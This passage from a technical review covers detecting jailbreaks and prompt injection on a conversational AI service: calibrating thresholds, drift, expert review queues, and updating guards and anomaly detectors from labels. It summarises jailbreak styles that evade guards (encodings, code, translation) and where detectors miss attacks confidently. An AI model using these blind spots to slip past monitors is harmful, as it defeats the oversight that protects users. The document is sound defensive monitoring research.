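| After the first stage | 70 | about 100,000 | 0.07% |
| After the second stage | 63 | about 1,000 | 5.9% |

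Eleven people could now read the whole list in a day. The price is seven more missed attacks, which reduces overall recall to 63%.

The 1% figure is hard to achieve because the second stage receives only conversations that the first has flagged. If both stages flag the same harmless oddities, the second might keep 10% of the false alarms, leaving 10,000. The stages should therefore use different kinds of evidence.

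*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a two-stage system that Anthropic built to block requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first stage is a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's own activations and needs almost no extra compute. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate language model evaluates the exchange, and the system combines the two scores (55% probe, 45% language model). In tests on attempted jailbreaks, the probe's scores were less correlated with those of a separate classifier than the scores of two separate classifiers were with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers.

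Anthropic ran the system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%. On 10 million exchanges a day, that would be 550,000 escalations and 5,000 flags. The 0.05% includes any real attacks, so at most 0.05% of traffic was falsely flagged. But these classifiers detect known kinds of harm, and it would probably be harder to reach such a low rate with an anomaly detector for unknown tactics.

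The first stage could flag so much because escalation does not block the user. In an earlier version, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of attacks from their internal tests, and used the second stage to control the number of refusals. An operator with a review queue can also set a low first threshold, since an attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second.

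### From review capacity to a threshold

The operator can decide how many conversations to flag based on how many cases experts can review. If experts can read 1,000 cases a day and the second stage keeps 1% of false alarms, the first stage can flag about 100,000 conversations a day, or 1% of traffic.

To turn that target into a threshold, the operator scores a calibration set C of harmless conversations and takes a quantile. In the notation of Tehabsim and colleagues,

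τ_α = Q_{1−α}({s(x) : x ∈ C}),

where s(x) is the score of conversation x and α is the target false positive rate. For α = 1%, the threshold is the score that 99% of the calibration conversations fall below.

A small calibration set gives an unreliable threshold. With *n* conversations and a target false positive rate of α, about *n*α conversations lie above the threshold, and the actual rate typically differs from the target by a fraction of about 1/√(*n*α). Tehabsim and colleagues used 200 prompts and a 5% target, so only about ten prompts lay above the threshold. They estimated that chance alone could push the measured rate up to about 9%. For a 0.01% target, even a million harmless conversations would leave a typical error of 10% of the target.

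A small error in the threshold can greatly change how many attacks a detector catches. In one test, the MTK detector caught 11% of one attack family at an actual false positive rate of 5.4%, and 100% at 7.6%. The family's scores fell in a narrow range just below the first threshold.

Their results also suggest that the 70% recall in the example is optimistic. They tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals, each on four models, and averaged recall over twelve known attack families. At a 1% target, none of the sixteen combinations had an average recall above 41.6%. MTK's recall on Llama-2 fell from 57% at a 5% target to 12.5% at 1%.

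An operator can also set a limit on the share of false alarms among the flagged cases. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes this approach using conformal p-values, which rank each new score among calibration scores. The standard procedure, named after Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the p-values of all *m* conversations and finds the largest *i* for which

p_(i) ≤ q·i/m.

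It then flags the *i* conversations with the smallest p-values. Under the method's assumptions, the expected share of false alarms among them is at most *q*.

With 10 million conversations and *q* = 50%, flagging 100 cases requires the 100th-smallest p-value to be no more than 0.000005. As *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) points out, a conformal p-value cannot be smaller than 1/(*n* + 1), so the operator would need about 200,000 attack-free calibration conversations. In this example, an unread log of that size would contain about two attacks. If those two had the highest scores in the log, no conversation scoring below them could get a p-value small enough to be among the 100.

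### How drift breaks the calibration

A threshold keeps its false positive rate only while harmless conversations keep getting the same scores. The scores can change because users change, as when Tehabsim and colleagues applied a threshold set on curated prompts to real ones. *SpecGuard* (2026) reports the same problem in a detector for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input switches on. Harmless summarisation requests had lower and more varied scores than structured tasks, which brought them closer to the scores of triggered inputs. The detector could still separate harmless from triggered summarisation requests fairly well (AUC 0.874), but a threshold from another task would have been wrong. *SpecGuard* recommends recalibrating on representative traffic from the service instead of training a new detector for each task.

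The scores can also change when the company updates the model. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained linear probes on a model's activations, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then replaced the model with an updated version. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten of 18 tests of public model updates and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, which would mean about 1.5 million false alarms a day in the example.

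AUC changed by at most 0.0058 in these tests. AUC measures only whether attacks score higher than harmless prompts, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it but does push more harmless prompts over the threshold. Suppose harmless scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of harmless prompts. If an update moves the mean to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.2, the same threshold flags 6.4%.

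Shire and Kim found that such a calculation, using only the new mean and standard deviation, came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90.5% of 63 test cases. It was less accurate when the rate had moved substantially (77.3% of 22 cases). To correct the threshold, the operator only has to rescore the harmless prompts saved from the original calibration with the updated model and take the quantile again. In the nine tests of the first group of updates, this brought the average false positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target, without new labels. The operator still needs labelled attacks to find out whether recall has changed too.

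When the users change, the operator needs recent conversations to recalibrate, because old prompts don't reflect the change. The operator could recalibrate every day so that the top 0.01% of traffic always goes to review. This fixes the workload at 1,000 cases but hides a surge in attacks. If the number of attacks rose from 100 to 10,000, the queue would still contain 1,000 cases. Counting how many conversations pass an older, fixed threshold would show the increase.

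### Which cases to put in the queue

When there are more alarms than experts can read, the operator needs a rule for choosing among them. The choice also determines what the detector can learn from the experts' labels. Researchers call this active learning, because the system selects which examples experts label.

| Rule | Cases it selects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | The least normal conversations | Can fill the queue with near-copies of one oddity |
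| Greatest uncertainty | Those closest to a classifier's decision boundary | Passes over attacks that the classifier confidently calls safe |
| Diversity | Suspicious conversations that differ from one another | Can spend labels on isolated oddities |
| Random sampling | Any conversation, with equal probability | Almost never selects a rare attack |

Das, Islam and colleagues (2018) argue in *Active Anomaly Detection via Ensembles* that the highest-scoring cases in anomaly detection are both the most likely anomalies and among the most informative to label. Anomalies are rare, so the boundary between them and normal cases lies near the top of the ranking, and labels are most informative near that boundary. In ordinary classification, the highest-scoring cases are usually the ones the model classifies with the most confidence, so labelling them improves it little.

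They tested this with an isolation forest, a set of random trees that split the data until each point is alone. Unusual points become isolated after fewer splits. The method treats every final region of every tree as a small detector and computes

Score(x) = w · z,

where z holds the scores from several thousand of these small detectors and w holds their weights. The weights start out equal, and expert labels then adjust them. The argument depends on that starting point being roughly right. When the team began with random weights instead, the system used more queries before it found the first few anomalies.

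The experiments used ten public datasets, including thyroid tests and network connections, with between 1,191 and 286,048 records each. The computer looked up the known class of each case it selected instead of asking a human expert, using up to 300 labels per dataset in the main tests. The forest found significantly more anomalies with these labels than without them.

Das and colleagues also compared three ways of choosing three cases at a time: the three highest scores, three at random from the top ten, and three from the top ten that lay in regions with little overlap. The simulated expert saw more classes with the last method on most datasets, and the method found about as many anomalies as always choosing the top case.

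This is encouraging for a review queue, where the 63 real alarms might be near-copies of one template. After reading three of them, an expert would learn more from 60 different cases than from the other 60 alarms. But anomalies made up between about 1% and 7% of these datasets, which is at least roughly a thousand times the share of attacks in the example. None of the datasets contained conversations, and the simulated expert never made mistakes.

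### A test with a security analyst

*Living-Off-The-Land Command Detection Using Active Learning* (Ongun, Tian and colleagues, 2021) compares several rules on text commands that real attackers wrote to misuse programs already installed on Windows computers. The data came from a Microsoft security product. Like jailbreaks, these commands can look much like legitimate use.

Their system, LOLAL, combines two scores. The first measures uncertainty as the gap between a classifier's two most probable classes. If it gives a command a 48% chance of being harmless and a 45% chance of belonging to one malicious class, the gap is only three points, so the command ranks high. The second is an anomaly score,

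A(x) = −log P(x | class c),

where c is the class the classifier predicted. A command gets a high score if it looks unlike other members of its own class. LOLAL takes the most uncertain and most anomalous commands from each class in turn, so a common class cannot fill the list.

The first experiment used 1,987 commands that analysts had already labelled. Each run started with ten labels and added five per round. The table shows the F1 score, with its standard deviation in brackets.

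| Rounds | Uncertain and anomalous | Uncertain only | Anomalous only | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.85 (0.06) | 0.76 (0.34) | 0.78 (0.21) | 0.80 (0.12) |
| 15 | 0.90 (0.06) | 0.77 (0.34) | 0.80 (0.22) | 0.78 (0.20) |
| 20 | 0.91 (0.04) | 0.88 (0.13) | 0.89 (0.07) | 0.87 (0.08) |

The mixture did best throughout and varied least, while neither rule by itself clearly beat random sampling. By 20 rounds, the differences were small.

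Random sampling had an advantage here that it would not have on a live service. About 77% of the labelled commands were malicious, so five random commands included almost four attacks on average. In the example of 10 million conversations, only about one in 20,000 random batches of five would contain any attack. The experiment is therefore better evidence for mixing uncertainty with anomaly scores than for how well random sampling performs.

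In the second experiment, Ongun and colleagues trained the classifier on all 1,987 labelled commands and applied it to the full set they came from, which contained 10,522 commands picked out by detection rules. In each of three rounds, a security analyst labelled the 25 most uncertain and the 25 most anomalous commands that still had no label. The analyst confirmed 58% of the classifier's "malicious" verdicts in the first round, 63% in the second and 73% in the third. This share rose from 60% to 82% for uncertain commands, while for anomalous ones it fell from 56% to 50% and then rose to 65%.

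The increase may have happened because the labels improved the classifier, but with one analyst, 150 labels and no comparison group, it may also have happened because later rounds contained easier cases. The experiment shows that one person could keep up with a queue of this kind for a few rounds.

### Confident mistakes

Uncertainty is a poor guide if the guard makes its mistakes with confidence. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested three public detectors of prompt injection, with thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless prompts from one dataset. He then measured severity,

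S = average of (1 − p) over the missed attacks,

where p is the detector's estimated probability that the input is an attack. A severity of 0.5 would mean that the detector was unsure about the attacks it missed. Across the shifts he tested, the share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%, but severity always stayed between 0.99 and 1.00.

The missed attacks therefore had almost the same scores as millions of harmless conversations, and a search for uncertain cases would not have found them. A common measure of calibration would have been of little help either, because it averages errors over attacks and harmless inputs. For one detector tested on harmful instructions hidden in documents, this error was 0.06 overall but 0.91 on the attacks alone. An operator is more likely to find such attacks by selecting some cases with a separate anomaly score, provided the attacks score as unusual.

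A small random sample of conversations is also worth including. It will rarely contain an attack, but it represents ordinary traffic without bias, so the operator can use it to check the false positive rate and recalibrate. Conversations chosen for their high scores cannot serve this purpose because they overrepresent unusual traffic.

### Why missed attacks are hard to count

Experts find false positives as they work through the queue, but missed attacks never reach it. In the example, the first stage leaves 30 attacks among 9.9 million unflagged conversations, or one in 330,000. An unflagged conversation is therefore almost certainly harmless, but that would be true even if the detector had missed every attack.

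If experts audit a random sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations, it will contain an average of 0.03 missed attacks, so there is a 97% chance that it contains none. If a share p of unflagged conversations are attacks, the chance of finding none in the sample is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.03%. An operator whose experts find none can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the share is below about 0.03%.

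If 0.03% of the 9.9 million conversations were missed attacks, the detector would have missed nearly 3,000. So the audit is compatible with a recall from about 2% (70 caught and nearly 3,000 missed) to nearly 100%. If the detector missed only 30 attacks, experts would have to read 330,000 conversations on average to find one of them.

### Targeted audits, user reports and bug bounties

A targeted audit samples conversations that are more likely to contain missed attacks. Auditors could start with the conversations that the second stage rejected. In the example, about 99,000 conversations were rejected, including seven attacks, so a random sample of 10,000 of them would contain 0.7 attacks on average, 23 times as many as a sample of the same size from unflagged traffic. Auditors could also sample conversations that scored just below the threshold, came from new accounts, or resemble a confirmed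 attack.

Choosing which unflagged traffic to audit biases the results. An audit of traffic scored just below the threshold finds attacks that the detector nearly caught, but would miss the confident mistakes that Biswas describes. Searching the unflagged traffic with another model is cheaper than using people, but the second model may miss the same attacks.

If auditors sample each group at a known rate, they can correct for the unequal coverage by weighting each attack they find by one divided by its chance of selection. Suppose they read 5,000 of the 99,000 rejected conversations and 5,000 of the 9.9 million others. An attack from the first group then counts as about 20, and one from the second as about 1,980. The estimate is unbiased if the auditors recognise every attack they read, but it is very unstable, because finding just one more attack in the second group raises the total by almost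 2,000.

User reports cost little and can include attacks that were not flagged by any score. They are most useful when the user is the victim, as when a hidden instruction in a web page makes an assistant send an unwanted email. Someone who has succeeded with a jailbreak has no reason to report it, so reports skew towards visible harm to the account holder. They also include complaints about refused requests, which help to identify false positives.

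User reports can give a rough estimate of recall if users find attacks independently of the detector. Suppose users report 20 attacks that use the new tactic, and the detector had already flagged 14 of them. The estimated recall is 70%, with a 95% range of about 46% to 88%. This is much more informative than the empty audit, but the estimate is too high if the attacks users notice are also the easiest for the detector to catch.

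Bug bounties pay outsiders to find attacks, so the operator gets examples whose purpose is known. In the programme that Cunningham and colleagues used, participants looked for one strategy that would make the model answer eight dangerous questions in detail. They submitted about 198,000 attempts against the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours. Only one attack counted as high-risk, meaning that it made the model answer more than five of the questions at least half as well as an unprotected model would.

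Such a programme rewards the attacks its rules describe. This one favoured strategies that work across many questions about weapons, so it would give little information about fraud or jailbreaks that work only once. Bounty attempts also don't show how common a tactic is among ordinary users. A lack of reports is weak evidence of safety. For the earlier two-stage system, no bounty participant found a strategy that answered all eight questions in detail, but expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and substantial effort.

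Bounty submissions can also leak between training and test data, because one participant may send hundreds of variations on the same idea. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by testing their probes on about 7,000 exchanges, all from participants whose work had never been used to train classifiers.

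## Updating the detector from expert labels

After experts review the queue, the operator has a list of conversations labeled as attacks or harmless. The quickest way to use these labels is to reweight the detector's existing features. The operator can also retrain the network behind the anomaly score, extend the reference set, or retrain the guard model. In each case, one label also changes how the system treats conversations that no expert has read, which is both the purpose of the update and its main risk.

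### Reweighting an ensemble

Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues note in *Feedback-Guided Anomaly Discovery via Online Optimization* (2018) that a password file can look anomalous because programs access it differently from other files, but an analyst knows the reason and has no interest in it. If the detector is an ensemble of many small detectors, the operator can reduce the influence of the ones that cause such alarms.

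*Incorporating Expert Feedback into Active Anomaly Discovery* (Das, Wong and colleagues, 2016) introduced Active Anomaly Discovery (AAD), a method for updating a detector from expert labels. As in the isolation-forest experiments on choosing cases, the score is w · z, with weights that start out equal. Here each entry of z is the surprise −log f(x) from a detector that projects the data onto a random line and estimates the density f along it. In each round, an expert labels the highest-scoring unlabeled case, and AAD recomputes the weights from all the labels so far.

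Let q be the score that separates the top 3% of cases from the rest. AAD chooses weights that keep these penalties small:

| Expert label | Score above q | Score below q |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0 | q − w · z |
| Harmless | w · z − q | 0 |

The average penalty for attacks counts 100 times as much as the average penalty for harmless cases. Other terms encourage every labelled attack to score higher than every labelled harmless case, and keep the weights close to their starting values. If experts have found only harmless cases so far, AAD uses the case at q in place of an attack and encourages the harmless cases to score below it.

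The tests used public datasets and a simulated expert who was always right, with 60 labels for small datasets and 100 for large ones. AAD always found more anomalies than the same detector without feedback.

*Incorporating Feedback into Tree-based Anomaly Detection* (Das, Wong and colleagues, 2017) applies AAD to the isolation forest, giving every region of every tree its own weight. A "harmless" label lowers the weights of the regions that contain that case. The trees never change, so feedback cannot separate an attack from a harmless conversation that falls into the same regions in every tree. Fixed trees can also go out of date, so the 2018 version by Das and colleagues detects drift in a data stream and adapts the detector. *Effectiveness of Tree-based Ensembles for Anomaly Discovery* (Das, Islam and colleagues, 2019) reports that its streaming version was competitive with the one that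 has all the data from the start.

### A single step for each label

AAD solves an optimisation problem with several settings after each label. Siddiqui and colleagues replaced this with one small step. In the notation above, their simplest update is

w ← w + ηyz,

where y is +1 for an attack and −1 for a harmless case, and η is the learning rate. Suppose there are two features with weights of 0.5 each, and a harmless case ranks above an attack. The expert reads the harmless case and labels it. With η = 0.2, the update subtracts 0.2 × (0.9, 0.2) from the weights, which become (0.32, 0.46).

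| Case | Features | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Attack | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.50 | 0.43 |

The attack now ranks first, although no expert has seen it yet. Both scores have fallen, so a threshold of 0.5 set before the update would flag neither case. The operator has to recalculate the threshold whenever the weights change.

Siddiqui and colleagues also tested an update that compares the labelled case with the rest of the data. It gives each case a probability proportional to e^Score and averages the features of all cases under those probabilities. After a "harmless" label, it subtracts from the weights only the difference between the labelled case's features and that average. If the two cases in the table were the whole dataset, the new weights would be about (0.43, 0.56). The second weight rises because the harmless case has less of that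 feature than average. This update needs the scores of all conversations, or at least a sample, so it takes more computation.

Both updates come from online convex optimisation, which has guarantees for this kind of step-by-step learning. Under fairly general conditions, the total penalty after T labels exceeds that of the best fixed weights by an amount that grows no faster than √T, so the average excess per label shrinks towards zero. However, the guarantee applies to the penalty, which is only a proxy for finding attacks quickly. Even the best fixed weights may perform poorly if the features are poor.

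The method found anomalies faster than a detector without feedback on six large sets of benchmarks, and it improved on AAD. Siddiqui and colleagues then tested it on data from an exercise run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which a team attacked several operating systems. The malicious files and processes were extremely rare, and feedback brought them to the top of the list significantly earlier.

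### How far one label spreads

In the simple update, labeling a case z "harmless" changes the score of any other case z′ by −η(z · z′), so the score of z′ falls more when the two cases share more features.

Suppose an expert correctly labels three near-copies of the harmless case. The first weight falls from 0.5 to −0.04, and the second is now 0.38. Siddiqui and colleagues' version for trees doesn't allow negative weights, so it would raise the first to zero. An attack with features (0.9, 0.1), which originally scored 0.50, would then score only 0.04. If the first feature measured the amount of computer code in a prompt, labeling three harmless programming questions would hide every attack whose only unusual trait was its code.

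Kong, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Improve black-box sequential anomaly detector relevancy with limited user feedback*, limit this effect by adjusting whole groups of alarms within fixed bounds. Their method uses only the detector's scores, so it could also suit a company that buys its detector from someone else. It clusters the most anomalous cases and gives each cluster a relevance of

r = exp((d⁺ − d⁻)/d),

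where d is the cluster's share of those cases, d⁺ its share of the positive labels and d⁻ its share of the negative ones. It then multiplies the number of alarms from the cluster by r and keeps the detector's own order within the cluster. In one example, a cluster held 40% of the cases, all the positive labels and 20% of the negative ones. The formula gives exp(0.8/0.4), or 7.4, but the published value is 2.0, presumably because of the upper bound. The team also allowed at most five clusters, to avoid overfitting to a few labels.

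They tested this on performance records from internet companies, with 20 labels for each of five batches. Across four detectors, precision rose by 5 to 9 percentage points and recall by 0 to 3. Half the labels in each batch were positive, but an operator looking for rare attacks would seldom have such a high share of positives.

Labels that confirm attacks can also bias the detector too strongly toward similar activity. In the 2017 paper, Das and colleagues warn that weighting one of their ranking terms too heavily makes the method concentrate on regions where it has already found anomalies, and discourages exploration. An operator who wants to find new tactics would gradually be left with a second guard model instead of an anomaly detector. As a precaution, the operator can fill part of the queue using the original, equal weights.

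### Learning a new boundary with Deep SAD

Reweighting can't help if none of the existing features separates an attack from ordinary use. The operator then has to retrain the network that produces the features. Deep SAD, which Ruff and other colleagues described in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2020), does this with many unlabelled examples and a few labelled ones. The network turns each input x into a vector φ(x), and its distance from a fixed centre c is the anomaly score. Training minimises

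(1/(n+m)) Σ_i ‖φ(x_i) − c‖² + (η/(n+m)) Σ_j (‖φ(x̃_j) − c‖²)^{ỹ_j} + (λ/2) Σ_l ‖W_l‖².

- **The first sum** covers the *n* unlabelled conversations. It pulls them all towards the centre, on the assumption that nearly all of them are harmless.
- **The second sum** covers the *m* labelled conversations. For a harmless one, ỹ is +1 and the term is again the squared distance, so training pulls it inwards. For an attack, ỹ is −1, which turns the squared distance into its inverse, so training pushes it outwards. Here η sets how much labelled examples count.
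- **The third sum** keeps the network's weights W_l in each layer small, which reduces overfitting. λ sets how strongly it does so.

An attack's penalty is the inverse of its squared distance from the centre, so missed attacks count most. An attack at a squared distance of 0.25 adds a penalty of 4, while one at a squared distance of 4 adds only 0.25. For harmless conversations, the penalty grows with distance, so the worst false alarms add the most. Training pushes labelled attacks away from the centre without pulling them together, so the method doesn't rely on future attacks resembling the labelled ones.

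The first sum weakens the effect of expert labels when a new tactic has already spread. Suppose experts have labelled 10 attacks, the log contains another 300 that use the same tactic, and the network places them all at the same distance d from the centre. With η = 1, their combined penalty is proportional to 300d² + 10/d², which is smallest when d² is about 0.18. The unlabelled copies therefore keep the labelled attacks near the centre. If the operator finds and removes those 300 copies before training, nothing in the first two sums keeps the 10 attacks there, so searching the log for close matches to each confirmed attack is worthwhile.

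In *Detecting Irregular Network Activity with Adversarial Learning and Expert Feedback* (2022), Rathinavel, Muralidhar and colleagues also use labels to retrain a network, in their case for wireless signals. They run the model many times with random parts of it switched off, and send experts the cases on which the runs disagree most. Retraining pulls the labelled anomalies into one group and the labelled harmless cases into another, and pushes the two groups apart. Deep SAD, by contrast, doesn't require anomalies to form a group. Grouping them could help detect further examples of the same tactic, but a new tactic may have little in common with the group.

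### Extending the reference set

A simpler response to a false alarm is to add the conversation to the reference set, as Feng and colleagues did with 20 harmless Swahili conversations. The false-alarm rate on Swahili fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, while average recall on MOOD's harmful conversations stayed at 44.8%. No expert had to review the examples because they were translations of conversations already labelled safe. On a live service, someone who knows the language, or is relying on a translation, would first have to check that the conversations were harmless.

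It may seem surprising that 20 examples were enough, but the Mahalanobis formula explains it. Suppose a small share ε of the reference set lies at a distance δ from the rest in some direction, where the others have a variance of σ². For a new conversation at the same place, that direction adds about

δ²/(σ² + εδ²)

to the squared score. However large δ is, this can't exceed 1/ε. In a reference set of 40,000 conversations, 20 examples give an ε of 0.0005, so the language alone could add at most 2,000 to the squared score, which corresponds to a distance of about 45. Distances in MOOD typically ranged from 50 to 100, so a limit of this size could bring many of the conversations back below the threshold.

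The repair could make the detector miss harmful conversations in Swahili, and perhaps in related languages, because the direction now counts for less in every conversation. A Swahili jailbreak could still score high if it were unusual in some other way. But MOOD has no harmful Swahili conversations, so the unchanged recall doesn't show that the repair was safe for that language.

With nearest-neighbour scores, each label affects fewer conversations. If the score is the distance to the tenth-nearest reference conversation, adding one harmless example hardly changes any scores. It takes about ten similar examples to make a region count as normal, and scores elsewhere don't change. Correcting the detector therefore takes more labels, but a mistaken generalisation from a label does less damage.

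### AI2 and the first full loop

The updates so far change the anomaly detector itself. AI2, which Veeramachaneni and colleagues described in 2016, instead used the labels to train a second, supervised model. The system looked for outliers in computer logs with several unsupervised detectors, and security analysts labeled the highest-ranking cases. It then used both the supervised model and the outlier detectors to choose the next cases to label.

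On a dataset of 3.6 billion log lines, Veeramachaneni and colleagues reported that AI2's detection rate was 2.92 times that of unsupervised outlier detection, with less than a fifth of the false positives. The supervised model can help only with attacks that resemble something analysts have labelled, though the researchers presented the result as learning to defend against unseen attacks. For attacks unlike any labelled ones, AI2 still depended on the outlier detectors. This separation helps in finding new tactics, because labels about old attacks can't narrow the outlier search.

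Das and colleagues built their own version of AI2 to compare with AAD. It found more anomalies than AAD in a sample of 2,000 records about forest cover. On the full dataset of 286,048 records, both halves of AI2 had trouble finding the first anomalies, and it did poorly within its budget of 100 labels. Nearly 1% of those records were anomalies. If only one conversation in 100,000 is an attack, the supervised half may have no attacks to train on for much longer, unless the operator starts it with examples from bug bounties or user reports.

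### Retraining a guard from a few examples

For a conversational AI system, the guard model can take the place of AI2's supervised half. *Rapid Response* (Peng and colleagues, 2024) assumes that no defence stops every jailbreak in advance, and proposes that operators learn to block a whole class soon after seeing a few examples. A language model writes many variants of each observed attack, and the operator trains a classifier on them. After one example of each jailbreak strategy, the best of five such methods reduced the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on attacks like those observed, and more than 15 on attacks that differed from them. The benchmark supplied the observed attacks, so the study didn't test whether an operator would find them.

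Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to automate that step as well in *AdaptiveGuard*. They first tested Meta's LlamaGuard-8B on 100 plain unsafe requests, and it caught 72%. They then rewrote the same requests with three jailbreak methods. LlamaGuard caught 50% of the requests rewritten with a template, 20% of those rewritten with computer code and 12% of those rewritten with an encoding.

Their own guard is a much smaller model based on GPT-2. It measures each prompt's Mahalanobis distance from the safe and the unsafe prompts in its training data, and treats a prompt that is far from both as a new jailbreak. It then fine-tunes itself on that prompt with LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged.

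The detector flagged 95.5% of 1,050 jailbreaks made with ten methods, with a precision of 96.8%. This was probably an easy test. Yang and colleagues had limited the training prompts to fewer than 100 characters, to match what customers of a toll-road company ask its assistant, and many jailbreaks are far longer. The detector had also been given 17,176 prompts from a jailbreak collection as examples of outliers, and those examples may have included some of the ten methods.

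When updated on up to about 50 prompts from one jailbreak method, AdaptiveGuard needed a median of two updates to reach its best detection rate for that method, compared with four for LlamaGuard. Some methods took more, up to 38 updates. However, every prompt in these updates was a real jailbreak, because the team had selected the ones that its detector flagged correctly. On a live service, most outliers are harmless. If a group of customers began writing in Swahili, a system that treats every outlier as an attack would train itself to block them. Having an expert label each outlier before the update would prevent this, but AdaptiveGuard doesn't include that step.

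### Whether the guard forgets

Fine-tuning a model on new examples can make it worse at what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Yang and colleagues checked for this with 954 plain prompts, 640 of them unsafe. AdaptiveGuard's median F1 hardly changed during the updates and was 85% after them. Fine-tuning all the parameters instead gave 80%.

The 80% may be worse than it looks. A guard that called every prompt unsafe would have an F1 of

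2 × 640/(2 × 640 + 314) = 80%,

assuming that the paper's F1 refers to unsafe prompts. Full fine-tuning also caught 100% of the new jailbreaks in every test, so it may have produced a guard that flags almost everything. Even the 85% doesn't rule out many false alarms. If precision and recall were both 85%, the guard would flag about 30% of the harmless prompts.

In another experiment, one model learned all ten jailbreak methods in turn and reached 100% detection on each. Yang and colleagues conclude that it retained its knowledge of earlier attacks, but by their description, they tested it after each stage only on the method it had just learned. To find out whether it had forgotten the first method, they would have needed to retest it on that method after it learned the tenth.

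The usual way to keep new labels from undoing the effect of earlier ones is to mix old examples with the new ones in every update. AAD gets a similar effect by recomputing its weights from all the labels so far. The one-step update of Siddiqui and colleagues uses only the latest label, so a series of later labels can undo the effect of an earlier one.

### Storing attacks instead of retraining

An operator can also avoid forgetting by leaving the model alone and storing examples. Leng, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection*, keep one bank of hidden states from attacks and another from harmless prompts. Their system, MAAG, handles a prompt in three stages:

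1. It finds the most similar stored examples of each kind, averages them, and gives the prompt the label of the closer average.
2. One language model drafts a response to the prompt. Another checks whether the draft is appropriate, taking the first label into account, and sends it back for correction if not.
3. The system stores the prompt's hidden state under the final label. New entries first go into a short-term memory that it doesn't use for matching, and only novel attacks or high-quality examples move to the long-term memory.

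Both language models in MAAG's second stage are GPT-4o-mini, so the labels come from a model, not an expert. The abstract reports 98% accuracy, but the averages in the main results are lower, between 74% and 94% across five protected models. The reported accuracy and F1 are consistent with a test that contained only attacks, which would mean they measure recall and leave out false alarms. Leng and colleagues report few false alarms in separate tests with harmless prompts. MAAG's recall on requests translated into Zulu ranged from 19% to 92%, depending on the protected model.

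The team also tested the system without its first stage. On Llama-2, including the first stage improved detection of four of the six attack methods, raising recall on one from 57% to 76%. But it lowered recall from 88% to 60% on encoded requests and from 75% to 65% on requests split into parts. These two drops suggest that a wrong match in memory can override a correct judgement by the language models, although the paper calls both stages indispensable.

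Adding an entry to memory doesn't change the other entries, and an operator can delete any that cause trouble. But the closest stored attack may be too different from a new tactic to be useful, and an incorrect entry affects every similar prompt until someone finds it.

### False alarms and missed attacks

The same label has different effects in different parts of the system:

| Update | Response to a false alarm | Response to a missed attack | Main risk |
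|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Lower the weight of the features that caused it | Raise the weight of the attack's features | Other attacks may depend on a feature that lost its weight |
| Deep SAD | Pull the case towards the centre | Push it away, most strongly if it is near the centre | Unlabelled copies of the attack pull the other way |
| Reference set | Add the case | Remove it and its close matches, if they are in the set | Attacks close to an added case score lower |
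| Guard retraining | Add it as a harmless example | Add it as an attack, perhaps with variants | The guard forgets old attacks or blocks harmless prompts in the same style |
| Memory | Store it with the harmless examples | Store it with the attacks | A wrong match affects similar prompts |

Experts get many more chances to correct false alarms than missed attacks, because missed attacks don't reach the queue. The detector may have little to learn when they confirm an attack that already ranks at the top. In AAD, the penalty for such an attack is zero, though the label can still help keep later updates from lowering its rank. *Active Anomaly Detection for time-domain discoveries* (2019) applies a version of AAD to astronomy, and its model doesn't change after the expert confirms an anomaly.

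Feedback from the queue should therefore improve precision more than recall, as it did for Kong and colleagues. To improve recall, the operator needs attacks from audits, user reports and bug bounties. These labels are scarce, which is a reason to give them extra weight, as AAD does with its factor of 100. A pure distance score cannot directly use an attack that was never in its reference set. The operator could instead use such an attack in the guard or in a contrast score like Hua and colleagues', which compares the distances from harmless and malicious examples.

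### Who supplied the labels

Much of this evidence is about other kinds of data, and few of the tests involved an expert:

| Method | Data | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| AAD (2016 and 2017) | Public tabular datasets | Simulated expert who was always right |
| Siddiqui and colleagues | Benchmarks and computer activity | Known classes and known attacks |
| Kong and colleagues | Performance records over time | Sample of existing annotations |
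| Deep SAD | Images and tabular datasets | Existing class labels |
| AI2 | Computer logs | Security analysts, by design |
| MOOD's Swahili repair | Conversations | Translations of safe conversations |
| Rapid response | Jailbreak prompts | Attacks supplied by the benchmark |
| AdaptiveGuard | Jailbreak prompts | Outlier alarms, limited to real jailbreaks |
| MAAG | Jailbreak and harmless prompts | Two language models |

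The tests on conversational AI used labels from a benchmark or a model. AI2 was designed around human analysts, and Ongun and colleagues' experiment included one analyst, but both concerned computer security. None of these studies had experts label real conversations and then measured how well the updated detector caught the next new tactic.

The older results still support updating a detector from expert labels, since a few dozen labels improved the ranking on many kinds of data. They are weaker evidence of how much labels would help with conversations, because attacks are far rarer there than in the tabular datasets and experts may disagree about whether a conversation breaks the rules. An operator could measure the gain by replaying old logs, giving the detector each label only after the date the expert made it, and counting how many later attacks it finds with and without the updates.

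### Testing the update before release

An update can fix one case and weaken coverage elsewhere, so the operator should first run the old and new versions on the same test cases, using only cases that neither version has learned from. These should include new requests that use the reported tactic, older attacks sorted by family, and recent harmless traffic.

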